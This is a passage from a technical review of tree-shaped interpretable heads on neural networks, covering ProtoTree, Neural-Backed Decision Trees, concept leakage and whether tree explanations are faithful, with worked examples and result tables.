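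The number of cells is the main limitation. One cut on each of n features gives 2ⁿ cells, which is 1,024 for ten features and about 10¹⁵⁴ for the 512 features of an image representation. Most cells would be empty, but the basic method still computes them all. The cuts are also less flexible than the tests in an ordinary tree. With one cut per feature, the threshold is the same throughout the tree, so the tree could not use different heart-motion thresholds for patients with and without fluid around the heart.

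Yang and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary decision tree on 14 tabular datasets. Ten had at most 12 features, so one binned tree could handle them. The binned tree was more accurate than the ordinary tree on five of these, less accurate on four and equal on one. For the four wider datasets, they combined ten trees that each used ten randomly chosen features, so the model was no longer a single readable tree. The combined model was more accurate than the ordinary tree on one of these datasets but much less accurate on the other three (66.9% against 77.7%, 70.6% against 96.1%, and 49.0% against 93.9%).

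### Hard tests with straight-through gradients

A gradient-trained tree can avoid both hardening and the rapid growth in the number of cells if it stays hard throughout training. Marton does this with a dense representation of the tree, in which each node stores a selection score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree makes a prediction, each node tests only the feature with the highest score. During training, the straight-through estimator passes gradients through both the choice of feature and the yes-or-no result of the test.

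This lets training move a node gradually from one feature to another. Suppose a node's scores are 1.2 for feature 17 and 1.0 for feature 212, and the other features' scores are low enough to ignore. A softmax turns these into weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The prediction uses only feature 17, but the gradient can still raise feature 212's score if testing that feature would lower the loss. Once feature 212's score exceeds feature 17's, the node switches to feature 212.

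A tree of depth eight on 512 features would need 255 × 512 × 2 = 261,120 trainable values for its tests, which is manageable. The number of trainable values grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas soft binning doubles its cells with each new feature. After training, a reader needs only the 255 selected features and their thresholds.

Marton reports state-of-the-art results for single trees on small tabular datasets. Unlike CART's greedy search, gradient descent can still change a poor first test. Marton also trains trees directly as policies for control tasks, so they need no conversion afterwards. Other approaches often train a neural or soft policy and then convert it to a hard tree, which can change the policy's behaviour.

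### Concentrating each test on a few features

Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, keeps the soft oblique tree but adds a penalty for spreading a node's weight over many features. If ρⱼ is feature j's share of the total absolute weight at a node with m features, the node's concentration is

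C = (Σ ρⱼ² − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

C is 0 when all the features have equal weight and 1 when one feature has all the weight. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus λ(1 − C̄), where C̄ is the average of C over the nodes. A related measure, 1/Σ ρⱼ², gives the effective number of features in a test.

If a node has weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the effective number of features is 1/0.625 = 1.6 and C is 0.5. Halving all the weights would halve an L1 penalty but leave C unchanged. Training can therefore lower an L1 penalty just by making every test softer, while the concentration penalty falls only if the shares change.

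Yang compared trees with and without the penalty on a table of 178 wines with 13 measurements and on 1,797 small images of digits with 64 pixels each. The results are averages over five runs:

| Dataset and penalty | Effective features per test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, none | 8.94 | 100.0% |
| Wine, L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% |
| Wine, concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% |
| Digits, none | 45.28 | 92.3% |
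| Digits, L1 | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| Digits, concentration | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The concentration penalty clearly simplified the tests but led to about two more mistakes on the 36 test wines. On the digits, accuracy rose slightly, although an L2 penalty raised it further, to 96.0%. The comparison with L1 uses only one strength for each penalty, and on the wine data λ was 50 times as large for concentration as for L1. A stronger L1 penalty might have simplified the tests more, so the table doesn't show which penalty gives the better trade-off.

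The digit tests also vary widely around their average. The largest weight in a test averaged 70% of the total, which could not happen if every test used about nine pixels equally. More likely, many tests depend on one or two pixels and some still use dozens. The routing is also still soft, so every path contributes to the prediction. Yang suggests keeping only the top feature in each test as a next step, but has not measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

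### Trees as solutions to an optimisation problem

*Learning Binary Decision Trees by Argmin Differentiation* (Zantedeschi, Kusner and Niculae, 2020) treats routing as an optimisation problem. Each node has a margin q, the smallest amount by which an input passes any test on the way to that node. If the input fails one of those tests, q is negative. The problem is to assign each node a value of 0 or 1 so that the sum of value times q is as large as possible. The solution assigns 1 to every node on the input's path and 0 to the others, as in a hard tree.

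This solution changes only in jumps, so Zantedeschi and colleagues let the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and add a squared penalty. Without pruning, the value of each node is then q + ½, clipped to between 0 and 1. If an input passes the root's test for going right with a margin of 0.2, the right node gets 0.7 and the left node gets 0.3. With a margin of 0.6, they get 1 and 0. An input that passes every test on its path by more than 0.5 therefore follows a single path, whereas a sigmoid always sends some of every input both ways.

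Argmin differentiation computes how the solution of an optimization problem changes when its inputs change, so backpropagation can treat the whole tree as one layer of a network. Where the value is not clipped, its derivative with respect to q is 1, and the gradient goes to the weakest test on the path because that test alone determines q.

The same problem can prune the tree. Each node gets an activity level between 0 and 1, which limits its value for every input and cannot exceed its parent's level. A penalty on the squared levels switches off nodes that are not useful enough. To find the best levels, the algorithm works as follows:

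1. Choose the best level for each node separately.
2. Find the node whose level exceeds its parent's and is the highest among all such nodes.
3. Merge that node's group with its parent's and choose the best shared level for the merged group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no node has a higher level than its parent.

This finds the exact solution in at most one merge per node, and it is much faster than a general-purpose solver.

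Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the method on five large tabular datasets. The table shows the two classification tasks, predicting clicks on links and detecting particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson. The single soft tree uses Kontschieder and colleagues' approach, the adaptive neural tree learns its own structure during training, and XGBoost combines many trees:

| Model | Click error | Higgs error | Training time, Higgs |
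|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 34.3% | 34.3% | 2 minutes |
| Single soft tree | 33.4% | 26.4% | 12 hours |
| Adaptive neural tree | 40.4% | 24.3% | 17 hours |
| Argmin differentiation | 33.4% | 22.0% | 5 hours |
| XGBoost | 33.1% | 23.3% | – |

On the Higgs data, the single tree made fewer mistakes than XGBoost and far fewer than CART. On the three regression tasks, it clearly beat CART and roughly matched the adaptive neural tree. But it is less transparent than CART's trees because its tests are oblique and a linear function or small neural network turns the node values into a prediction, so the leaf an input reaches doesn't determine the prediction.

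### Which methods have used learned features

The experiments cover very different kinds of input:

| Method | Features per test | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural decision forests | Many | Image features from convolutional networks, and tables |
| Tree Ensemble Layer | Many | Image features from convolutional networks, and tables |
| Frosst and Hinton's soft tree | All | Pixels, game boards and tables |
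| Argmin differentiation | All | Tables |
| Feature concentration | Mostly a few | Tables, 8 × 8 pixel images and game states |
| Soft binning | One | Tables |
| Marton's hard trees | One | Tables and control tasks |

Marton also includes an experiment that combines photographs of skin lesions with patient records. Otherwise, the methods designed for splits on one or a few features have mostly used inputs that people had already defined. Yang and colleagues mention attaching soft binning to a convolutional network only as future work.

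Restricting tests to single features might reduce accuracy less on a learned representation than on tabular data, because an extractor trained together with the tree could learn to rotate its features to suit such tests. Marton's trees are the most natural candidate for this joint training, because their splits stay hard and they can handle hundreds of features. The main risk is that, if the features are also quantised, the gradient reaching the extractor may have the wrong sign, because it passes through several straight-through estimates in a row.

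## Tree heads that test image prototypes or groups of classes

A stump is only as meaningful as the feature it tests. Two well-known tree heads for image classifiers use richer tests. ProtoTree tests whether an image contains something similar to part of a training photograph, such as a red throat. A Neural-Backed Decision Tree tests which group of classes an image fits better, such as animals or vehicles. Gradient descent can train either tree together with the extractor.

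### How ProtoTree tests for a part

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, built ProtoTree on the convolutional layers of ResNet-50. These layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell describes one patch of the image with a list of numbers, 256 for birds and 128 for cars.

Each node has a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The test works as follows:

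1. Compute the distance between the prototype and each of the 49 patches.
2. Keep the smallest distance, d.
3. Send a share e^(−d) of the image right and the rest left.

A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the image right, 0.69 splits it evenly, and 3 sends only 5% right. Going right therefore means the part is present, and going left means it is absent. Because only the closest patch counts, the part can be anywhere in the image. As in other soft trees, the prediction averages the leaves by path weight. Training needs only class labels.

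### From a soft tree to a small one with pictures

Learning the leaf probabilities by gradient descent gave worse results, so Nauta and colleagues adapted the voting rule from Kontschieder and colleagues. They update the leaves after every batch instead of making a separate pass through the data, which roughly halves the training time.

They also convert votes into probabilities with a softmax, which exaggerates differences. Suppose a leaf has 12 votes for one bird species, 4 for another and none for the remaining 198. Dividing by the total would give the leading species a probability of 0.75, but the softmax gives it 0.998. A leaf with almost no votes gives every species a probability of about 0.005. In the trained trees, most leaves either predict a single class or give all classes almost equal probabilities.

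The uniform leaves are useless for classification, so pruning removes every leaf whose highest probability is at most 0.01. It also removes any test left with no leaves on one side. Pruning reduced the bird tree from 511 prototypes to an average of 202, and the car tree from 2,047 to 195. That is close to the minimum of 199 tests for the birds and 195 for the cars.

A trained prototype is a list of numbers, so to show it as a picture, Nauta and colleagues replace it with the closest patch from the training images, choosing only from classes that the tree can still reach below that node. For birds, the average distance to the replacement was 0.002, which changes the share going right by at most about 0.2%. Accuracy stayed at 82.2% through both pruning and replacement.

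### Accuracy on birds and cars

The table gives averages over five runs on the CUB bird photographs and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet is the earlier prototype method that adds up similarity scores instead of using a tree:

| | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average tests per image | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Longest path | 9 | 11 |
| Accuracy, soft tree | 82.20% | 86.58% |
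| Accuracy, leaf with the largest path weight | 82.19% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy, hardened tree | 82.07% | 86.43% |
| Accuracy, ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy, best uninterpretable network compared | 87.5% | 93.8% |

ProtoTree was more accurate than ProtoPNet with about a tenth of the prototypes, but it was 5 to 7 percentage points behind the best networks. Averaging the predictions of five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% on birds and 91.5% on cars, but a reader then has to follow five trees with about 1,000 prototypes in total.

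These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tree. ProtoPNet used a smaller extractor, ResNet-34, and ProtoTree's bird extractor was pretrained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs. Nauta and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an ordinary one-layer head on the same extractor, which would show how much the tree reduces accuracy.

The tree also needs enough leaves. At depth 7, it had only 128 leaves for 200 bird species, and its accuracy was 41.8%. Adding one more level raised accuracy to 81.0%, and levels beyond depth 9 made little difference.

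### Why hardening cost so little

Hardening the bird tree caused only about eight extra mistakes on the 5,794 test images, although other soft trees lose much more accuracy when hardened. The small loss is probably mostly due to the tree's leaves. After pruning, there is about one leaf per class, and each leaf gives nearly all its probability to its class. The soft tree's probability for a species is therefore almost the same as the path weight of that species' leaf, so choosing the leaf with the largest weight can hardly change the prediction. The two methods agreed on 99.9% of the bird images.

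In Moayyedi and Yang's experiment, by contrast, there were 64 leaves for four classes. Small weights from many leaves could add up to give a class the highest total, and hardening discards all but one of those weights.

Following the larger share at every node is more demanding, because an error near the root rules out the correct leaf. But ProtoTree's loss encourages decisive tests. With one leaf per species, the probability of the true species is the product of the shares along a single path. To reach 0.9 after eight tests, each test has to give the correct branch a share of about 98.7%. The hardened tree made the same prediction as the soft one for 98.7% of the bird images and 99.2% of the car images.

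### What a prototype does not explain

A picture is much easier to take in than 256 weights, but it doesn't show whether a match depends on colour, shape or texture, because the network measures similarity in its own feature space. One prototype matched a photograph of a tree swallow, and Nauta and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the bird's white chest or a curved branch. They found that the similarity people see can differ from the similarity the model computes (see the next section). Prototypes near the root were also sometimes less clear, probably because a single patch has to divide a large and varied set of species.

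Some prototypes show the background instead of the bird. One node uses a green leaf to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water. The tree makes this bias easy to find, but a person still has to correct it.

### A class hierarchy from the final layer

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, turn a network's existing one-layer head into a tree. The weights for each class form a vector, and the class's score, a weighted sum of the features, is the inner product of that vector with the representation. Two classes with similar vectors get similar scores on most images. The hierarchy uses this:

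1. Scale each class's weight vector to length 1.
2. Merge the most similar classes or groups, and repeat until they form a single tree.
3. Give each group the average of its classes' vectors.

Each node routes an image by taking the inner product of the image's representation with each child's vector and converting the results into probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose there are four classes, three features, and an image of a cat with the representation (−0.125, 0.5, 5):

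| Class or group | Vector | Score for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2.9 |
| Dog | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −3.1 |
| Car | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.4 |
| Truck | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.2 |
| Cat and dog | (0.8, 0, 0) | −0.1 |
| Car and truck | (−0.8, 0, 0) | 0.1 |

The cat and dog vectors are 1.2 apart, as are the car and truck vectors, while each animal vector is 1.8 from each vehicle vector. Clustering therefore pairs cat with dog and car with truck. A group's score is the average of its classes' scores, so the tree can run on the network's ordinary outputs and needs no extra weights.

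The root gives the vehicles a probability of 0.55 and the animals 0.45. Hard inference sends the image to the vehicles, where car has a higher probability than truck, so the tree wrongly predicts a car. Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along each path. The cat gets 0.45 × 0.998 = 0.449, the car 0.55 × 0.646 = 0.355, the truck 0.195 and the dog 0.001, so the tree predicts a cat. The root gave the animals the lower probability because the very low score for dog pulled down their average.

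Soft inference here chooses the leaf with the largest path weight, as ProtoTree can. It can recover from a low-confidence mistake near the root, but it has to compare every leaf, and the path given as the explanation can follow a node's less probable branch, as in Frosst and Hinton's trees.

### Training the groups as well as the classes

Ordinary training would do little to fix the root in this example, because the original head already gives the cat a probability of 0.885, for a cross-entropy of only 0.12. The cat's path probability has a cross-entropy of 0.80, almost all of it from the root. Wan and colleagues add this second cross-entropy to the training loss and call it the tree supervision loss. Its weight starts at zero and grows during training, because applying it while the class vectors are still nearly meaningless slows learning. Unlike in two-head training, the tree's structure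 stays fixed and the gradient passes through its tests.

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 on three sets of small photographs, with 10, 100 and 200 classes:

| Dataset | Original network | Hard, no tree loss | Soft, no tree loss | Hard, with tree loss | Soft, with tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.32% | 94.38% | 94.50% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 57.63% | 61.93% | 74.29% | 77.09% |
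| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 39.57% | 45.51% | 61.60% | 63.77% |

Without the extra loss, the tree was far less accurate than the network on the two larger problems. With it, soft inference nearly matched or exceeded the network's accuracy. Results were similar for WideResNet, a larger network, where soft inference reached 97.55% on CIFAR-10 (compared with 97.62% for the original network), 82.97% on CIFAR-100 (82.09%) and 67.72% on TinyImageNet (67.65%). On ImageNet, a tree on EfficientNet reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original.

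But the loss also improves the ordinary head. When trained with it, ResNet-18's original one-layer head reached 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet. The tree was about equal to this stronger baseline on CIFAR-100 and more than two points worse on TinyImageNet.

Hard inference reduced accuracy more here than in ProtoTree, by 2.2 points on TinyImageNet with ResNet-18 and 3.3 with WideResNet. Both kinds of tree have about one leaf per class, so pure leaves alone are not enough to keep the loss small. Each test must also clearly favor one branch, and an average over dozens of classes may not separate two groups cleanly.

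Accuracy also depends on the choice of hierarchy. On CIFAR-100, a classic tree grown by information gain on ResNet-18 features reached 64.45%, while a hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories, reached 74.08%. WordNet groups birds with cats rather than planes, for instance, even though birds and planes often appear against the sky.

### Names as hypotheses

A node with two children effectively tests a weighted sum of all the features, such as 512 of them, using the difference between the children's vectors as the weights, so the test is oblique. The test has no name of its own, so Wan and colleagues name each group of classes afterwards by finding the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. Cats and dogs, for example, become "mammal". But WordNet has few categories for visual properties, and some nodes in the CIFAR-100 tree seem to group classes by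 a cylindrical shape or a blue background.

Running images of new classes through a node tests whether its name fits. The root of one CIFAR-10 tree sorted animals and vehicles from unseen classes correctly 80% to 95% of the time. But a name can mislead. A tree sent 88% of seashore photographs to a group of vehicles that usually appear against blue backgrounds, although the photographs contained no vehicles. A smaller and less accurate network put frogs, cats and aeroplanes in one group, which has no obvious name.

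The trees generalised better than the original network to unseen classes. Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 71 TinyImageNet classes of animals and vehicles. The tree's root put 74.8% of the images on the correct side, whereas the original network predicted a class of the correct kind for 66.1%. For separating carnivores from hoofed mammals, the figures were 67.8% and 51.4%. This larger gap is less convincing because the original network could also predict "truck" or "ship", while the tree's node had only two options. The comparison for animals and vehicles is fairer because every CIFAR-10 class is one or the other.

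### How people used the explanations

Wan and colleagues ran three studies comparing the tree with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction. All used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

The most direct study measured whether people could spot mistakes. Each participant saw three images, one misclassified, with explanations but without the final predictions. Participants found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Random guessing would find about 200, so the tree helped only modestly, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. About 37% of the tree's mistakes happened at the last test, which participants were not shown.

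Another study used images so blurred that people classified only 27.2% of them correctly without help. With predictions and explanations from both a tree and a network, they got 42.5% right. The two models disagreed on every image, and each was correct on 30% of them. Participants sided with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues count this as greater trust in the tree, although it was no more accurate than the network on these images.

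The last study asked people which explanation they trusted more when the two models made the same prediction. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree's. When that prediction was wrong, the share rose to 73.5%. None of the studies tested whether people could carry out the tree's calculations.

### Tree heads on vision-language models

Later work moved tree heads from convolutional networks to vision transformers. *ViT-NeT* (Kim et al., 2022) and *ViTree* (Lao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) both report higher accuracy than competing methods on tasks with many similar classes. More recent trees use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, so the trees' tests can use words.

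Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, put a tree on CLIP, a model that maps images and phrases into the same feature space. They keep CLIP frozen and build the hierarchy by clustering the average image features of each class. A language model proposes visual phrases, such as "pointed ears", and each node uses the image's similarity to a small set of them to choose a branch. The table compares this tree with a one-layer head on the same features, and with a tree that uses random dictionary words:

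| Dataset | One-layer head | Tree with chosen phrases | Tree with random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.59% | 91.59% | 76.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.53% | 72.29% | 62.00% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 95.00% | 84.60% | 72.76% |
| CUB | 71.68% | 65.68% | 47.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 75.25% | 70.79% | 64.89% |

The readable tree loses between 3 and 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because its nodes are limited to phrases. This limit makes the nodes easier to name but removes information. When Wang and Paschke let each node use all of CLIP's features, as in a Neural-Backed Decision Tree, accuracy on CIFAR-10, UCF-101 and CUB came within 0.8 points of the one-layer head.

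The names are not fully reliable either. Random phrases still gave 64.89% accuracy on TinyImageNet, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on what the phrases mean. In one example, the tree used "orange streaks" to recognise a kingfisher that had none. The trees in this comparison also had only four inner nodes. With 200 bird species, each node had about 50 branches on average, which is far from a series of yes-or-no tests.

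A language model can also answer the test at each node directly. *ACT* (2025) does this for text, adjusting the wording of the questions during training, and reports competitive accuracy on problems with two classes. Results on images are much worse. In *MYOPIA* (2026), Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2 trees that a language model had written and people had corrected. The traffic-sign tree, which also appears in *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), tests the sign's shape first and then details such as an exclamation mark.

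All three models were less accurate on all four datasets when they followed the tree than when they chose a class directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 57.7% on traffic signs, from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10, from 72.8% to 46.7% on photographs of everyday objects, and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits. Following the tree also took 2.5 to 6.3 times as many calls to the model.

As with errors in predicted concepts, small errors add up along a path. On the everyday objects, GPT-4o answered 89.3% of the questions correctly in a separate test, and a typical path had about six questions. Six independent answers at that rate would all be correct 51% of the time, which is close to the accuracy that Mesabah and colleagues measured. Questions that divided the classes evenly were also harder, with 81.6% answered correctly compared with 88.2% for uneven ones. The link is weak, but it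 suggests that information gain, which favours even splits, tends to select harder questions.

GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 date from 2024, and newer models may answer the questions more reliably. Mesabah and colleagues also suggest keeping several branches open or letting the model backtrack. Soft inference recovered the cat in the four-class example in a similar way.

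## Whether the tree's explanation is faithful

A tree built on CLIP recognised a kingfisher by "orange streaks" that the bird didn't have. Its path correctly recorded what the tree computed, but anyone who took the words literally would have believed something false about the bird.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how a model reached its prediction. For a tree head, this depends on whether the tree describes the model in use and whether the tree's features mean what their names suggest. Faithfulness is separate from whether the explanation helps people make better decisions, which only studies with people can settle.

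### Which head makes the prediction

After two-head training, the user has to choose which head to rely on. If the tree makes the predictions, its path shows exactly how each prediction was computed from the features. Anyone with the feature values can repeat the computation, although some tests on the path may be unnecessary to justify the prediction. The network that extracts the features is still opaque, and the user has to accept whatever accuracy the tree has.

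If the neural head makes the predictions, the tree is only a stand-in, and its value depends on agreement. The accuracies of the two heads limit how high or low agreement can be. Suppose the neural head is right on a share a of the inputs and the tree on a share b:

- Both must be right on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, or on none if this is negative. They may disagree on all the others, because two wrong answers can name different classes.
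- They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − b| of the inputs.

If the neural head has accuracy a and the tree has accuracy b, the fraction of images on which they agree lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the neural head makes 20 mistakes on 100 images and the tree makes 40. If they never get the same image wrong, they agree on 40 images. If the tree also makes all 20 of the neural head's mistakes, they agree on 80.

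These limits show how little we know about the trees that Ali and colleagues trained. Their neural classifier was right on 79.8% of the bird images. If the CART tree beside it was only as accurate as their soft tree, at 39.0%, the CART tree and the classifier would agree on between 19% and 59% of the images, so even in the best case the tree would wrongly explain about four in ten of the classifier's predictions.

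### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Measuring agreement requires inputs that neither model saw in training. Many papers call this agreement "fidelity", but it is unrelated to the feature fidelity score from the two-head experiments.

A tree can agree with the network on most inputs and still explain none of its mistakes. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images. A tree that classifies every image correctly agrees with the network 95% of the time but differs from it on every mistake. Another tree that repeats all 50 mistakes and disagrees on 50 images the network gets right also has 95% agreement, but it would be far more useful for investigating the errors.

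Agreement on the inputs that the network gets wrong should therefore be reported separately. This requires a large test set, because with only 50 mistakes, a measured agreement of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The tree also needs examples of mistakes to learn from, and a network that is almost always right on its training images makes very few.

Two models can also predict the same class for different reasons. A network might recognise gulls by the sky behind them while the tree tests for webbed feet. They would agree on photos of gulls against the sky, but not on one of a gull in a car park. Hada and colleagues switched off the neurons that their tree had identified, which is a stronger check because it tests whether the network depends on the same features.

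### What a statistical guarantee adds

A tree may agree with the network on the examples used to build it and much less on new ones. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, limit this risk with the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. One chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement, ε, and a tolerable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. If |H| is the number of possible trees and k is the number of disagreements allowed on the training examples, the required number of examples is

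m ≥ (1/ε) [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k.

With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1, trees of three tests and up to ten disagreements, the general formula gives 277 examples. This case is easy to check directly. A tree that disagrees with the network on more than 20% of inputs would disagree on at least 55 of the 277 examples on average, and the chance that it disagrees on ten or fewer is about one in 10¹⁵. Ozaki and colleagues count 3²² possible trees, or about 31 billion, so the chance that any such tree passes is at most about one in 30,000. This direct calculation is safer than the general formula, because one step of the printed proof uses the smallest allowed value of m where the inequality requires the actual value.

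The study applied the method to four language models based on BERT, which fill in missing words. Each sentence described a person's birth period, location and occupation, and the model chose between "he" and "she". The trees relied mainly on occupation, and their most common rule linked nurses to "she".

However, the template allows only 360 different sentences, fewer than the 546 examples that the largest tree in the study required. Running the language model on all 360 would give the exact agreement, with no need for a guarantee.

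Images are too numerous to list in this way, but a separate test set usually gives a better guarantee than the PAC bound. The bound has to cover every tree the algorithm could have chosen, because the same examples are used to choose the tree and to test it. If a tree disagreed with the network on ten of 277 fresh examples, we could be 90% confident that the true rate of disagreement was below about 6%, compared with 20% under the PAC bound. A test set also works for any number of classes, while Ozaki and colleagues' theorem covers only two. Both guarantees apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

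### Concept leakage

Even if the tree makes the predictions, its path is misleading when a feature carries more information than its name suggests, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a leaf receives equal numbers of images of two woodpecker species, both with red crowns. A feature labelled "red crown" is at level 3 for 90% of the images of one species and 10% of the other, and at level 2 for the rest. Testing for level 3 gains 0.53 bits of information about the species, although the true crown colour is the same for every bird.

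In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that predicted concept probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then used only these two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was 69% accurate, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%, because they were "no" for every image.

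The probabilities leaked information about the digit because they depend on how far an image is from the boundary for each concept. A digit that slightly resembles a 4 gets a higher score for 4 than one that doesn't, and this difference helps identify the digit. The leakage occurred even though the first network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task.

Training the concepts and the class together can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, an input belonged to the positive class if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. Predicting the class from the true values of those two concepts gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores evidently also contained information about the unlabeled third concept.

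### Using a tree to find leaks

A decision tree can locate this extra information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that graded concept values give about the class once the true yes-or-no values are known. They measure it as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the concepts, and separately grow a tree that predicts the class from the true concept labels.
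2. Take the training images that reach one leaf. For the concepts tested on the way there, replace the true labels with the network's probabilities.
3. Try to grow the tree further from that leaf, with the same minimum number of images per leaf as before.
4. Treat the information gain of any new split as the leakage at that leaf.

The original tree had already used the yes-or-no labels as far as it could, so any new split must use the graded values. In one example, the original tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by testing whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%.

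On a dataset of the digits 6, 8 and 9, described by their length, thickness and width, leakage extended three of the tree's 15 leaves. In the most affected leaf, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, with a gain of 0.230 bits. When a jointly trained network supplied the concept probabilities, leakage extended six leaves, and the same leaf reached 80.7% accuracy with a gain of 0.968 bits. The smallest gains may be noise, since a tree can nearly always find a slightly useful split in its training data.

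The method can also confine leakage to the extended leaves, where a reader can see it. The table compares this with a tree that uses no graded values and one that uses them throughout. The tasks are to recognise digits from their shapes, to identify birds from 45 attributes, and to predict whether intensive-care patients survive:

| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on yes-or-no concepts | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
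| Graded values only in extended leaves | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
| Graded values throughout | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Ordinary network | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

Confining the leakage lowered accuracy by eight percentage points on the bird data, but very little on the patient data. All the trees were far less accurate than the ordinary network, mainly because the concepts left out so much information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo had deliberately withheld many of the bird attributes, and they measured less leakage as they added more attributes back.

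Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model that uses nothing else may be too inaccurate to be useful. He considers leakage benign if the model still responds correctly when a person supplies the true concept values, and proposes training models to do so. This defence is reasonable for a neural head but less convincing for a tree. People choose a tree in order to read its tests, and leakage can let a test separate two species by the network's confidence rather than by the concept the test names.

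### Whether quantised features can leak

Ali and colleagues' features have no names during training, so they can't leak information beyond what their names describe until a person names them. The risk then depends partly on the number of bits in each feature. If a feature has 16 equally common levels and the attribute it is named after is present at eight of them, knowing whether the attribute is present still leaves three bits of uncertainty about the level, enough to distinguish eight species. Ali and colleagues' four-bit bird features have this risk because training on class labels rewards any information that identifies the species.

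One-bit features cannot carry extra information this way, because they have no grades within "present" or "absent". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding concepts to yes or no as an improvised limit on the information that reaches the head. Rounding still lets some extra information through. For example, if a one-bit "red crown" feature is wrongly on for just one species without a red crown, it helps the head identify that species. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

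Feature fidelity wouldn't reveal the problem, because it ignores any class information a feature carries beyond its best-matching attribute. A better test is to replace the feature values with human labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a head's accuracy on predicted concepts with its accuracy on the true ones. If the head is less accurate on the true concepts, it was relying on something other than the concepts. For a quantised tree, one could set each named feature to its typical level for "present" or "absent" and count how many predictions change.

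A low leakage score does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared models and found one that scored almost zero because it predicted the class from the image without using its concepts.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

A picture can mislead in the same way a name can. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the patches that ProtoPNet treats as similar also look similar to people. ProtoPNet has no tree, but like ProtoTree it measures similarity in a learned feature space.

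In their first experiment, they took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to make the network find a prototype in the wrong place, such as finding the bird's head on its stomach. For each of 200 images, they tried this with the five best-matching prototypes. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 extractor and in 93.0% with ResNet-34.

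Training the network to resist such changes reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The experiment uses deliberately designed noise, so it provides little evidence of how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use.

The second experiment is closer to an accident that could happen in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. A ResNet-18 network correctly classified 80.2% of the test images when they had the same compression, but only 44.8% of the originals. It had learned to use the compression marks, yet its explanations still showed patches of birds. Compressing random training images from all species made the similarity scores much more stable but did not fully solve the problem.

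A ProtoTree trained on such data would probably have the same weakness. Its path would correctly show that a patch matched the prototype, but the picture would suggest that the match was based on feathers.

### Whether people notice wrong predictions

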